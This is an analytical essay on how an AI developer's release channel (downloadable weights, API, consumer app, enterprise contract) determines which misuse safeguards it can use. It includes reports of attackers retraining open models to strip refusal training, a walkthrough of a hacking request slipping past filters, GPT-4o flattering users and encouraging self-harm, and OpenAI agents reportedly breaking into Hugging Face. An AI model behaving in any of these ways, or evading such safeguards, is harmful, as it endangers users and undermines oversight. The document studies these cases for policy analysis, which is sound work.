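# How an AI developer's business model limits the safety practices it can adopt

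## Release channels and the safeguards at issue

A release channel is a way for an AI developer to let other people use its models, and one developer may use several at once. Some developers publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, so anyone can download and run it. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive its answers. Developers also run consumer products such as ChatGPT and serve companies and governments under contract.

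The release channel affects safety because many precautions against misuse work only on machines controlled by the developer or a company acting for it. A filter in a data centre cannot block a request that someone types into a copy of the model running at home. If one developer adopts a good safety practice, can competitors that reach their users through a different channel adopt it too? If not, could all of them meet the same standard for the risk that remains after every safeguard is in place, but by different means?

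### Who runs the model and who is watching

In their plain forms the four channels differ as follows.

| Channel | Who runs the servers | Who sees the prompts | Who knows the user | Who can withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | The user, or a host the user picks | Whoever runs the copy | Often nobody | Nobody, once copies are in circulation |
| API | The developer | The developer | The developer knows the paying customer, who may have users of its own | The developer |
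| Consumer product | The developer | The developer | The developer, as far as the account details go | The developer |
| Enterprise or government deployment | The developer, a cloud company or the customer | Depends on the contract | The developer knows the organisation; the organisation knows its staff | Depends on the contract and on whose machines hold the weights |

Most developers of "open" models publish the weights but withhold the training data and code, so the models are not open source in the sense programmers usually mean. For this reason, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) prefers the term open-weight. It sets out a seven-step scale that runs from models no outsider can use, through chat interfaces, APIs and APIs that also allow fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own examples), to releases of weights, data and code with no restrictions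 on use.

A model that is free to download can still be expensive to run. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimated that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, needs at least eight Nvidia H100 chips at about $25,000 each, or roughly $200,000 before the cost of servers. Users who can't afford that can rent hardware or choose a smaller model, such as a reduced version of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's R1 that runs on a personal computer.

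Many users of open-weight models use them through a hosting company. Any company with servers can offer these models, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* names Amazon, Microsoft and the specialist firms Together AI and Fireworks among those that could. A host can inspect prompts, knows which account sent them and can shut off the service, much as the developer of a closed model can. But the customer can move to another host or to private hardware, and the original developer has no part in the arrangement.

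A developer may also keep a model closed and still be unable to see how customers use it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to other companies' closed models through Amazon Bedrock. According to AWS, these developers have no access to logs, prompts or answers, because AWS copies each delivered model into accounts that only AWS can enter. AWS's own monitoring varies by model, even among models from the same developer. Under its *Data retention* rules, AWS keeps nothing from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, but it keeps prompts and answers from the newer Claude Fable 5 for up to 30 days and may have people review them. For OpenAI's closed models, it keeps only the traffic that an automatic classifier has flagged, and *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* exempts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models from that rule.

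### The safeguards

Training-data filtering and refusal training both shape a model's weights, so every copy of the weights carries their effects. Filtering removes dangerous material, such as certain virology papers, before the model learns from it. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, said in October 2026 that it had removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to publish. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the filtered model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions. Nobody independent had verified those figures. Even if accurate, they show only a partial reduction, and the filtered model still outscored its predecessor.

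In refusal training, the developer uses human ratings and examples of past attacks to train a model to decline harmful requests. If the model already has a dangerous ability, that ability stays in the weights. Bengio and colleagues also point out that developers need a specific example of a failure before they can train against it, and that attackers keep finding new failures.

Filters, misuse monitoring and customer vetting operate around the model, so they work only if someone controls the service. A filter is a separate program that checks the model's inputs or outputs and blocks what looks harmful. Bengio and colleagues rate filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, though they take extra computing power and some attacks get past them. In misuse monitoring, a developer or host looks for signs of malicious activity across multiple exchanges and closes accounts.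 This is difficult because an attacker can split a task into innocent-looking pieces and ask for each in a separate conversation. Before providing access, the seller can also vet customers by checking who they are and sometimes what they intend to do. Anthropic, for example, offers its Claude Mythos 5 model only to approved partners.

A developer can also withhold a model's weights. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released the latest edition of its flagship Qwen model without its weights, although earlier Qwen models are among the most downloaded in the world. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* summarises DeepSeek's written rule for the same decision. Under this rule, DeepSeek may publish the weights of a model weaker than the best existing open-weight model. If a model matches or beats that one but falls short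 of the world's frontier, DeepSeek must apply strict mitigations, test the model with its guardrails off, obtain explicit approval and consider widening access in stages. DeepSeek withholds the weights of a frontier model unless it can show a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and its safety red lines.

The last safeguard is withdrawing or repairing a model after release. The company hosting a closed model can correct a fault for all users at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which significantly hinders casual wrongdoers, according to Bengio and colleagues. Removing the model does little about copies that people have already saved.

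### One request through four channels

Suppose a man wants a program that will break into a hospital's patient records through a flaw in its remote-login software.

Someone trying to misuse a model might start with a consumer chatbot. The developer learns little about him from his account, so it can do little vetting. One filter checks his message, the model is trained to refuse harmful requests, and another filter checks the model's response. If he words his request in a way that gets past all three, the exchange may still be logged. A reviewer who finds it can close his account, and the developer can tighten the filters for all users.

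Over an API the obstacles are similar, and Solaiman and colleagues add that the developer can authenticate users, limit how fast they send requests and block them at any time. But authentication doesn't always identify a malicious user. He may have a stolen key, or he may be using an application that another firm built on the API, in which case the developer sees the firm's account and perhaps nothing about him. Blocking that account would also cut off the firm's honest users.

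An enterprise contract will probably keep out a malicious user who has no organisation behind him, but it will not keep out a rogue employee of a real customer. Some contracts provide for zero data retention, under which the provider does not store prompts and outputs. A filter can still block the employee's requests as they arrive, but nobody can review them later. If his employer buys the model through Bedrock, AWS would do any human review. On a military network the developer may see nothing at all, so the customer's own security staff would have to catch him. Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it has no visibility into Claude and no "kill switch" for it once the Pentagon has deployed the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026).

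An attacker who downloads a model's weights needs no account. The model may refuse at first, but he can retrain it to comply or look for a copy that someone else has altered. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026) reports that Anthropic screens queries to its closed models for hacking and biological-weapons risks and can shut accounts, whereas a downloaded model has no such screening and its developer cannot revoke access. If the developer filtered the training data well, the altered model may comply but write a poor program, and the attacker would have to supply the missing knowledge. If he runs the weights through a hosting service, the service can filter his prompts and ban him, but he can go elsewhere.

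Attackers use models of this kind. Ding and Anderson report that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. DeepSeek also runs a hosted service, so the hackers may have used that rather than downloaded copies.

### Four kinds of limit

When a developer says that it cannot adopt a safeguard, the word may cover quite different situations.

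Sometimes the safeguard is technically impossible. No developer can recall weights that strangers have saved, or read prompts on a machine it has no connection to. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". But often the safeguard is impossible for only one party. In a joint paper that Help Net Security describes in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable" once others hold the weights. A company running the model for its own staff can still install filters and keep logs, but nobody can make every holder of the weights do so.

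A contract or law can also rule out a safeguard that would otherwise work, and such restrictions can change quickly. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that prompts to earlier Claude models on Bedrock stayed inside AWS. When Claude Fable 5 arrived in June 2026, customers had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and answers for 30 days, with human review and no zero-retention option. Less than three months later, Anthropic dropped the requirement after pressure from business customers, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. By then, OpenAI had announced a system for monitoring misuse without retaining prompts. AWS now does the reviewing on Bedrock and grants zero retention for these Anthropic models to customers who qualify for Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards programme.

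Contracts can also fail by including a safeguard that nobody can enforce. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its Llama models, but Özcan and colleagues note allegations that the models were used for Chinese military purposes anyway.

Cost is a softer limit. Filtering a training set big enough for a large model is expensive, and Bengio and colleagues add that filters make errors and can lower the quality of the data. A large company may absorb the expense where a small one would not. Vetting takes staff time and drives some customers away. Companies seldom publish what safeguards cost them, so outsiders have trouble telling whether a developer cannot afford a safeguard or would rather not pay for it.

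Developers also forgo some safeguards they could adopt. Other developers of open-weight models could in principle use Moonshot's filtering, and any developer can decline to publish weights. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish, after minimal evaluation, the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release openly.

These distinctions matter to any claim that a practice "cannot" spread between competitors. If the obstacle is technical, neither public pressure nor a legal duty will get the safeguard adopted in that channel, and a regulator would have to ask for a substitute or restrict the channel. If the obstacle is contractual, new terms or a change in the law can remove it. If the obstacle is cost, cheaper tools can lower it, and a rule that binds every competitor keeps the careful ones from losing business to the rest. If a developer has simply decided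 against the safeguard, it can reverse that decision.

Outsiders also have reason to check the claim, since companies and governments have interests in it. Anthropic's "no kill switch" statement helped its case against the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply chain risk. The government had earlier argued in a California court that Anthropic "could attempt to disable its technology" during military operations, as AFP reported in The News. The two sides therefore disagreed about whether a safeguard was technically possible, and the answer mattered to both their legal cases.

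### Four views

People who agree on most of these facts draw different conclusions. One view is that the release channel determines which safeguards are possible, so developers who publish weights will never adopt a practice that depends on running the servers. Another is that choosing a channel is a safety decision, so a developer is responsible for the safeguards it gave up by publishing. Advocates of openness hold that wide distribution makes AI safer because defenders get the same tools as attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* gives their example, in which Hugging Face used an open-weight model to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. A fourth view is that all developers should be held to the same level of remaining risk but be free to meet it with any safeguards their channel allows.

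## The view that the release channel decides which safeguards are possible

If safeguards such as filters and account bans need a service that the developer controls, developers who publish their models' weights can't use them. Competing developers can then never settle on one set of safety practices, even if they are all willing to.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the fullest statements of the argument. It explains how a developer should handle the risks of publishing a model near the frontier. Tse, Galeev and their colleagues work for Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that grew out of Tsinghua University and publishes the GLM models. Z.AI benefits commercially if outsiders regard open release as manageable, so its staff had little reason to exaggerate what a developer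 loses by releasing weights.

### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

The framework accompanies a more general one, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which Concordia AI wrote with Shanghai AI Lab. It sorts models into three zones. A developer can release a green-zone model with standard precautions. A yellow-zone model is tolerable only with stronger safeguards and specific authorisation. The developer suspends the release of a red-zone model.

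The release channel matters most in the yellow zone. The general framework relies there on vetting customers, restricting API inputs and outputs, and overseeing where and how customers deploy the model. Tse and colleagues point out that all three require the developer to control the interface between users and the model, and that a developer loses that control by publishing the weights.

Tse and colleagues mostly recommend a slower or narrower release instead. The developer could give the weights only to vetted researchers and auditors, approve people before they download, or sell API access while it decides whether to publish the weights. It should also build what safeguards it can into the model, and hosting platforms should add their own. But Tse and colleagues offer no equivalent of customer vetting or API filtering that a developer can apply once anyone can download the model. Their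 main recommendation is to delay that point, which strongly supports the view.

The green zone is also harder to reach for a model with published weights, because the remaining risk has to be acceptable both for the model itself and for versions that other people have stripped of safeguards or retrained to cause harm. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer can no longer suspend its release, and hosting platforms and others who handle copies have to respond instead.

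To decide how much risk is too much, Tse and colleagues consider four dimensions:

- **Deployment environment** is the setting in which people use the model, including its users, the laws that apply and any oversight.
- **Threat source** is whoever or whatever could cause harm, from a malicious user to a fault in the model.
- **Enabling capability** is what the model can do towards a harmful end when it runs without extra safeguards.
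- **Societal resilience** is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

The first version of the general framework had three dimensions: environment, threat source and capability. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, by Chen, Ren and colleagues, applied that version to a range of risks. Resilience, a fourth dimension, accounts for a possible benefit of openness, since defenders get the weights too. A model crosses a threshold when the danger from the other three dimensions exceeds what society can absorb. Tse and colleagues give no formula for this and ask developers to make an overall judgement.

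They conclude that a published model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. They give no figures, but an invented example shows the reasoning. Suppose a hosted model becomes too dangerous when it scores 70 on a test of hacking skill with its safeguards running. Another model scores 60, but a well-equipped group could retrain it to score 70. If the developer plans to publish the second model's weights, it should treat 60 as too high. The threshold may have to drop further because nobody will be filtering requests, and because the weights will reach every kind of user, from casual users to groups with the resources of an AI company. Casual users don't need the skill to remove safeguards themselves, because a professional team can do it and republish the result for anyone to download.

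Hardware costs limit this danger somewhat. The largest models need so much computing power to run and retrain that Tse and colleagues expect the risk from them to lie mainly with well-resourced groups. They also say that thresholds for open models could rise over time if outside researchers find and fix problems. But they do not say how much lower the thresholds should start, so two developers could follow the framework and make different decisions about similar models. The framework also leaves out the risk of humans losing control of AI systems, because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases it.

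### Why control ends with the download

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain why extra effort by the developer would not restore the lost control. The 22 authors, who include researchers from universities, the UK AI Security Institute and Hugging Face, want open-weight models to have a future alongside closed ones.

Filters are the simplest case. Developers can publish a filter with the weights, and an honest company may welcome it, but an attacker will switch it off.

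Removing refusal training takes more work, but Casper and colleagues report that people have retrained thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. Altered open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The researchers write that a determined user can undo the safeguards in any model with enough data and further training, so defences can at most make the work burdensome.

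Hosted models face a similar attack when a developer sells fine-tuning through its API, because a customer can submit examples that teach the model to comply with harmful requests. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, note that the developer can detect this and revoke the customer's access. The developer can do neither when someone fine-tunes downloaded weights.

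Two OpenAI releases show why it matters whether a developer can recall a model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face alone when Casper and colleagues wrote.

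Nobody can monitor all those copies from one place, so the developer also loses much of the information it needs to design better safeguards for the next model. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers study abuse of comparable hosted models to infer what may be happening with downloaded ones, but they acknowledge that this does not fully make up for the lost information.

Zhang (2026) says in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that developers lose control of a model once its weights are publicly available, so any precaution that needs this control has to come before publication. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that prevention alone is not enough once weights are public, and prioritizes tools for tracing harmful models already in circulation.

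These losses matter because open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK institute found the best open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities.

### Safeguards by channel

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reviews many of the safeguards for open models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of 12 companies' policies by the evaluation organisation METR, adds the protection of model weights from unauthorised people. The argument holds for this safeguard, because a company cannot apply it to a model whose weights it has published.

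Each entry below describes what the original developer can do. Companies publish few prices, so "cheap" and "costly" are rough estimates. "Costly" means the limit is cost, and brackets show any other kind of limit. Most published accounts compare open weights with hosted access in general, so many entries for consumer products and contracts are inferred from who runs the servers.

| Safeguard | Downloadable weights | API | Consumer product | Enterprise or government deployment | Source |
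|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data filtering | Costly | Costly | Costly | Costly | UK AI Security Institute |
| Refusal training | Cheap to add, but users can remove it (technical) | Cheap | Cheap | Cheap | Tse and colleagues |
| Input and output filters | Unavailable (technical) | Cheap | Cheap | Cheap on hosted servers | Casper and colleagues |
| Labels on AI-generated output | Unavailable in any enforceable form (technical) | Cheap | Cheap | Cheap on hosted servers | Tse and colleagues |
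| Misuse monitoring | Unavailable (technical) | Costly | Costly | Costly; later review of prompts is unavailable where nobody stores them (contractual) | Casper and colleagues; AWS |
| Customer vetting | Unavailable (technical) | Costly | Costly | Cheap for the organisation, costly for its individual staff | Tse and colleagues |
| Withdrawal or repair | Unavailable for existing copies (technical) | Cheap | Cheap | Cheap on hosted servers; unavailable on classified networks, by Anthropic's account (technical) | Casper and colleagues; Axios |
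| Staged release | Costly before publication, unavailable afterwards (technical) | Cheap | Cheap | Cheap | UK AI Security Institute |
| Protecting weights from theft | Unavailable (developer's choice) | Costly | Costly | Costly | *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* |
| Outside audit with full access | Cheap | Costly, and only by invitation (developer's choice) | Costly, and only by invitation (developer's choice) | Costly, and only by invitation (developer's choice) | UK AI Security Institute |
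| Outside research that needs the weights | Cheap | Unavailable unless the developer shares them (developer's choice) | Unavailable unless the developer shares them (developer's choice) | Unavailable unless the developer shares them (developer's choice) | Tse and colleagues |

Most of the technical limits fall under downloadable weights, as the view predicts. The enterprise and government column fits the view less well. If Anthropic's account is right, a developer has about as little control over a closed model on a classified network as over a downloaded one. The safeguards a developer can use therefore depend more on who runs the servers and what the contract allows than on whether the model is labeled "open" or "closed".

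Open release makes outside scrutiny easier. Researchers can audit a published model without permission, and they can attack it with the same public tools a criminal would use. Some interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, is impossible without the weights. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek's R1, whose release allowed independent safety research on a model near the frontier.

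The UK AI Security Institute's researchers consider full-access audits one of the two most important techniques for open-weight models, alongside training-data filtering. They explain that testing only a model's answers cannot reveal what someone could make it do by modifying it. They want these audits to inform the decision to publish, when the weights are still private, so the developer has to invite the auditor in, just as the developer of a closed model would. An audit after publication may be free to the developer and may uncover a serious danger, but the weights are already public by then.

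### Whether lost tools mean less safety

A developer that publishes weights has fewer ways to reduce risk, but this does not mean that more risk remains. That would follow only if no other measure could reduce the risk as far, which Tse and colleagues do not claim. Their green zone covers models weak enough to publish even if other people remove the safeguards. A weak model without filters may well be safer than a powerful hosted model with them.

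The comparison is harder when an open-weight model and a hosted model are equally capable, and capable enough to be worrying. Whether the open model can be as safe then depends largely on whether safeguards inside its weights survive tampering, and researchers have had more success with filtering training data than with refusal training. In a talk titled *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper argued that existing methods can meaningfully reduce the risks of open-weight models. Those methods could still leave more risk than a well-run hosted service would. Tse and colleagues warn that estimates of the remaining risk are more uncertain for open models, so a developer might reach the same level of safety but be unable to prove it.

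Hosted safeguards can fail as well. Tse and colleagues concede that the contrast between open and closed models is "less clean in practice", since customers have used fine-tuning APIs to override the safeguards of hosted models. A developer that can monitor its customers may also do it badly. The table shows which safeguards a developer can use, but a "cheap" entry is not evidence that the safeguard works.

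The release channel also doesn't explain why developers of open models neglect safeguards that remain available to them. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight language models released in 2025. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss had a published test of what the model could do after hostile retraining, and none of the reports mentioned staged release. Z.AI's report on GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five kinds of safeguard that Casper and colleagues looked for. They caution against reading silence as neglect, since a developer may do things it doesn't report. But a developer can still test a retrained copy before publishing a model's weights. Casper and colleagues suggest that one reason for the missing safeguards is that private companies currently have limited incentives to develop robust ones for open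 models.

Some of the lost safeguards could also return in another form. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes stricter release conditions for more advanced models, with the weights of some perhaps going only to verified users. That would bring back customer vetting, but the release would no longer be fully open. The vetting would also be weaker than for an API, because a company can cut off a dishonest API customer but can't take the weights back from a dishonest downloader, who can also pass them on.

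The strongest version of the view therefore applies only to individual models after their weights are published, not to everything a company does. Z.AI sells API access as well as publishing weights, and it gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3 and opened an API before releasing the weights. On its own servers, Z.AI can vet customers, filter requests and close accounts much as Anthropic or OpenAI can, so it could adopt those practices. They would protect less once the weights were public, because a rejected customer could download the same model and run it elsewhere.

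## The view that choosing a channel is itself a safety decision

Z.AI could have kept GLM-5.3 behind its API. A developer that publishes a model's weights knows what control it will lose, as OpenAI acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). According to the second view, a developer that publishes the weights anyway has chosen not to monitor the model, and cannot excuse the lack of monitoring by saying that it is impossible.

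Nobody knows how to make a powerful model fully resistant to tampering, but any developer can withhold a model's weights, as all developers already do until they publish them. Hosting the model as a service is harder. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) notes that the servers may cost more than an academic lab can afford, and suggests a shared hub that would host models for many developers. A lab without such a hub can still leave a dangerous model unpublished.

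On this view, a developer that releases a model's weights should also compare its safety with that of the same model behind an API and take responsibility for any difference, even if the model is as safe as an open-weight model can be.

### From GPT-2 to a gradient of release

Withholding a model became a public controversy in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of its four versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the company feared fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. It released the next two versions in May and August, and the largest in November. Meanwhile, four outside organisations studied issues such as misuse and bias, and OpenAI monitored forums where malicious users might gather. It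 found people discussing misuse but no sign that it was happening on a large scale.

The digital-rights group EFF criticized this "staged release" because OpenAI had given a few journalists access to the full model instead of sharing it with the public. Students at the Technical University of Munich and Brown University independently replicated GPT-2. One decided against publishing his version, but another group published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. OpenAI conceded that secrecy was no longer workable, since motivated people could reproduce the results.

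In 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights and sold access to the model through a new API. It limited the API to approved customers and uses, and reviewed each application before it could go live (OpenAI, 2020). Shevlane took this as an early example of what he calls structured access. A model is a file that people can copy, but a developer can let customers use it without giving them the file. The developer can then set rules for use and stop customers from removing them.

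Shevlane doesn't count GPT-2's release as structured access, because anyone who had one of the smaller versions could do what they liked with it. The smaller versions were also worse at everything, including harmless tasks. He gives Microsoft's chatbot DialoGPT as another example of partial secrecy working badly. The researchers worried that it produced offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. This left the model useless to users until they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of it.

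Irene Solaiman, who led the GPT-2 report and later moved to Hugging Face, describes six levels of release in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023): fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. Greater openness makes outside research easier and control harder. She sees risks in closed release too, because it concentrates power in a few rich companies. A closed model may also leak. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

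### The value of being able to reverse a decision

A developer can publish a hosted model later, but it cannot take back a published one. Waiting therefore has some value even when present evidence favors publication.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a developer is planning for the next two years and thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is dangerous in a way its tests have missed. If the model is safe, society gains 10 units of benefit a year from open weights and 6 from hosted access. If it is dangerous, open weights do 30 units of harm a year, while the hosted version does no good and no harm because its safeguards hold. After a year of hosting, the developer will know whether the model is dangerous.

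| Plan | Expected benefit, year one | Expected benefit, year two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Host for both years | 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 | 5.4 | 10.8 |
| Host for a year, then publish if safe or withdraw if dangerous | 5.4 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 14.4 |

Publishing now is better than keeping the model closed for both years, but waiting a year is better than either. If *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, publishing now is worth 20 − 80*p* and waiting is worth 16 − 16*p*. Waiting is therefore better whenever *p* is above one in sixteen, or about 6%. A developer that thinks the chance is lower than that should publish at once.

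The result also depends on the developer learning something from the year of hosting. If it learns nothing and publishes anyway, the total falls to 5.4 + 6 = 11.4, slightly worse than publishing at the start. The example assumes that hosted safeguards work perfectly and that no competitor publishes an equally dangerous model in the meantime. If one does, waiting may achieve little because much of the harm will happen anyway.

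OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows a developer finding a problem after release and reversing the change. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see from early use and user feedback that the model was flattering people and encouraging rash decisions. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions sent to the model with a user's messages. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

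The tests before launch had mostly looked good, and a small group of users had liked the new version. Some expert testers felt it was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for flattery, and the company went ahead. Hosting limited the episode to a few days, though it didn't stop the faulty model from reaching the public.

OpenAI had to look for dangers in gpt-oss before releasing it. It retrained copies of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and its internal safety advisers concluded that even these copies fell short of the company's "High" capability level. OpenAI also found that existing open models came close to the retrained copy on most of the biology tests, so publication would add little to what was already available. These precautions were sensible, but they covered only the dangers OpenAI had thought of. If gpt-oss turns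 out to have an unexpected fault, as GPT-4o did, OpenAI cannot roll back the copies already in circulation.

Control over a hosted model also helps against deliberate misuse. OpenAI (2024) told the US government that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. It argued that this would have been impossible if the weights had been public. That is hard to dispute, but the hackers could have turned to another model, so it is unclear how much the disruption set them back.

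### What withholding costs different companies

Any developer can withhold weights, but the cost of doing so depends on what it sells. Companies publish few figures on this, so most of these costs must be inferred from how each kind of business earns money.

A company that sells API access gives up little by withholding its model's weights, because keeping them private stops other hosts from undercutting it with its own model. It does lose some advantages. OpenAI cites brand, recruiting and a community of outside developers as reasons companies publish weights. Naveen Rao of the software company Databricks also argued that an open-weight model would give OpenAI a presence among people who don't want ChatGPT or its API, as Fortune (2025) reported.

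A company that makes its money from advertising can either publish its models' weights or withhold them. It sells advertisers the attention of people who use its apps, and it runs the models in those apps itself, so withholding the weights doesn't directly reduce its income. It would lose the unpaid work of outsiders who improve an open model, but it would also avoid helping a rival build a better app. Meta has done both, publishing its Llama models and keeping the later Muse Spark closed.

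A company that sells customisation loses much more by withholding its models' weights. Thinking Machines, the start-up run by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, published the weights of its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. It also offers the model on Tinker, its fine-tuning platform. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* reports that the company doesn't claim to have the strongest model and is betting that businesses want one they can customise. If it withheld the weights, it could still fine-tune Inkling for customers on its own servers, but they could no longer run the result wherever they liked. Offering that freedom is a large part of what distinguishes the company from OpenAI or Anthropic. Thinking Machines hasn't promised to publish its later models, so it may still decide to accept that loss.

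One technical compromise for a company in this position is to publish most of a model and keep some of its layers on its own server, so that nobody can run the whole model without its cooperation. Casper and colleagues list this among the possible steps before a full release, but they warn that constant traffic between the two parts slows the model down, and that researchers don't yet know how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing layers.

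A chip maker benefits when many organisations run models on their own hardware. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman et al.) estimates that DeepSeek's V3 model needs eight Nvidia H200 chips at about $32,000 each, or $256,000 before the cost of servers. If DeepSeek had withheld V3, some buyers would have used a hosted model instead. The host would also need chips, so Nvidia would keep many of its sales but depend more on a few large customers with bargaining power. Nvidia has invested in Thinking Machines.

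Cloud companies rent out computing power and can earn money from both open and closed models, as Amazon does through Bedrock. If developers withheld their model weights, cloud companies would lose some independence, because they would need an agreement with the developer of every model they offered. But they would still have developers as customers. Thinking Machines itself has reportedly signed a multibillion-dollar deal with Google Cloud.

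Withholding a model's weights therefore protects an API seller's main product, but a company built on open models would lose its own. Withholding would also deprive other developers of material to build on. For example, Thinking Machines used data generated by existing open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of Inkling's training.

### Commercial interest under the name of safety

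Withholding models suits companies that sell API access, so critics suspect them of citing safety to justify a commercial choice, and OpenAI has given them reason to. When OpenAI explained in 2020 why it was selling access to GPT-3 rather than publishing it, it listed revenue first, the size and running cost of the models second, and the ability to respond to misuse third. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) pointed out that the company had once withheld its text generator for fear of misuse and now wanted to sell the technology. In January 2025, after DeepSeek had cut into OpenAI's lead, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" over open source. OpenAI published gpt-oss that August. Competition seems to have influenced that decision at least as much as any new finding about risk.

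However, a mixed motive doesn't make the argument wrong. Nobody can recall weights once they are published. OpenAI's record also isn't purely self-serving, since it published the full GPT-2 after finding little misuse.

Outsiders can also check whether a company's caution matches the danger. Safety is a poor explanation for withholding a model weaker than ones anybody can download, or for keeping weights private while making little effort to monitor how the model is used.

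A developer with a commercial interest is still a bad judge of who should get access to its model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" that would decide who gets early access. The board would also protect auditors who might otherwise fear losing access after an unflattering report. Shevlane suggests that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access.

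### Whether a rule would choose the winner

Opponents argue that if a government required developers to withhold model weights, it would in effect choose which business model survives. API sellers would carry on as before, while their open competitors would lose their product. Power over AI would then be concentrated in fewer hands, and Solaiman counts preventing this among the most prominent reasons for giving people access.

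One reply is that the rule should target dangerous models rather than openness. Özcan and colleagues want how openly a model may be released to depend on how safe it has been shown to be, so developers could keep publishing models that meet the standard. OpenAI proposed that developers of the most expensive models should assess them for catastrophic risk however they release them, and that cheaper models should be exempt. It added that the best American AI industry would include both open and hosted models.

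Shevlane also doubts that publishing weights spreads power as widely as its defenders think. Each user can run the model freely but has no say in how others use it. Some tools also mostly help people who already have power. An employee, for example, can't use the company's surveillance software to monitor the boss. Shevlane argues that if the public is to have a say, a government or some other accountable body has to oversee the terms of access. Until one does, developers control those terms.

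These replies weaken the objection but don't fully answer it. A danger threshold formally treats all companies alike, but a company that depends on publishing frontier models would lose its best product, while a company that sells API access would lose almost nothing. That may be justified if the model is dangerous and the rule covers everyone who can build one, but a national rule would not cover foreign developers. The best open models trail the best closed ones by only months in cyber capabilities, so a foreign competitor might publish an equivalent within the year. The rule would then have delayed publication by a few months while harming the country's own open developers. That delay could still be valuable if defenders used it well, for instance if the operators of power grids and hospitals got early access to the model and could find and repair their weaknesses before an equivalent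 was published.

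## The view that wide distribution makes AI safer

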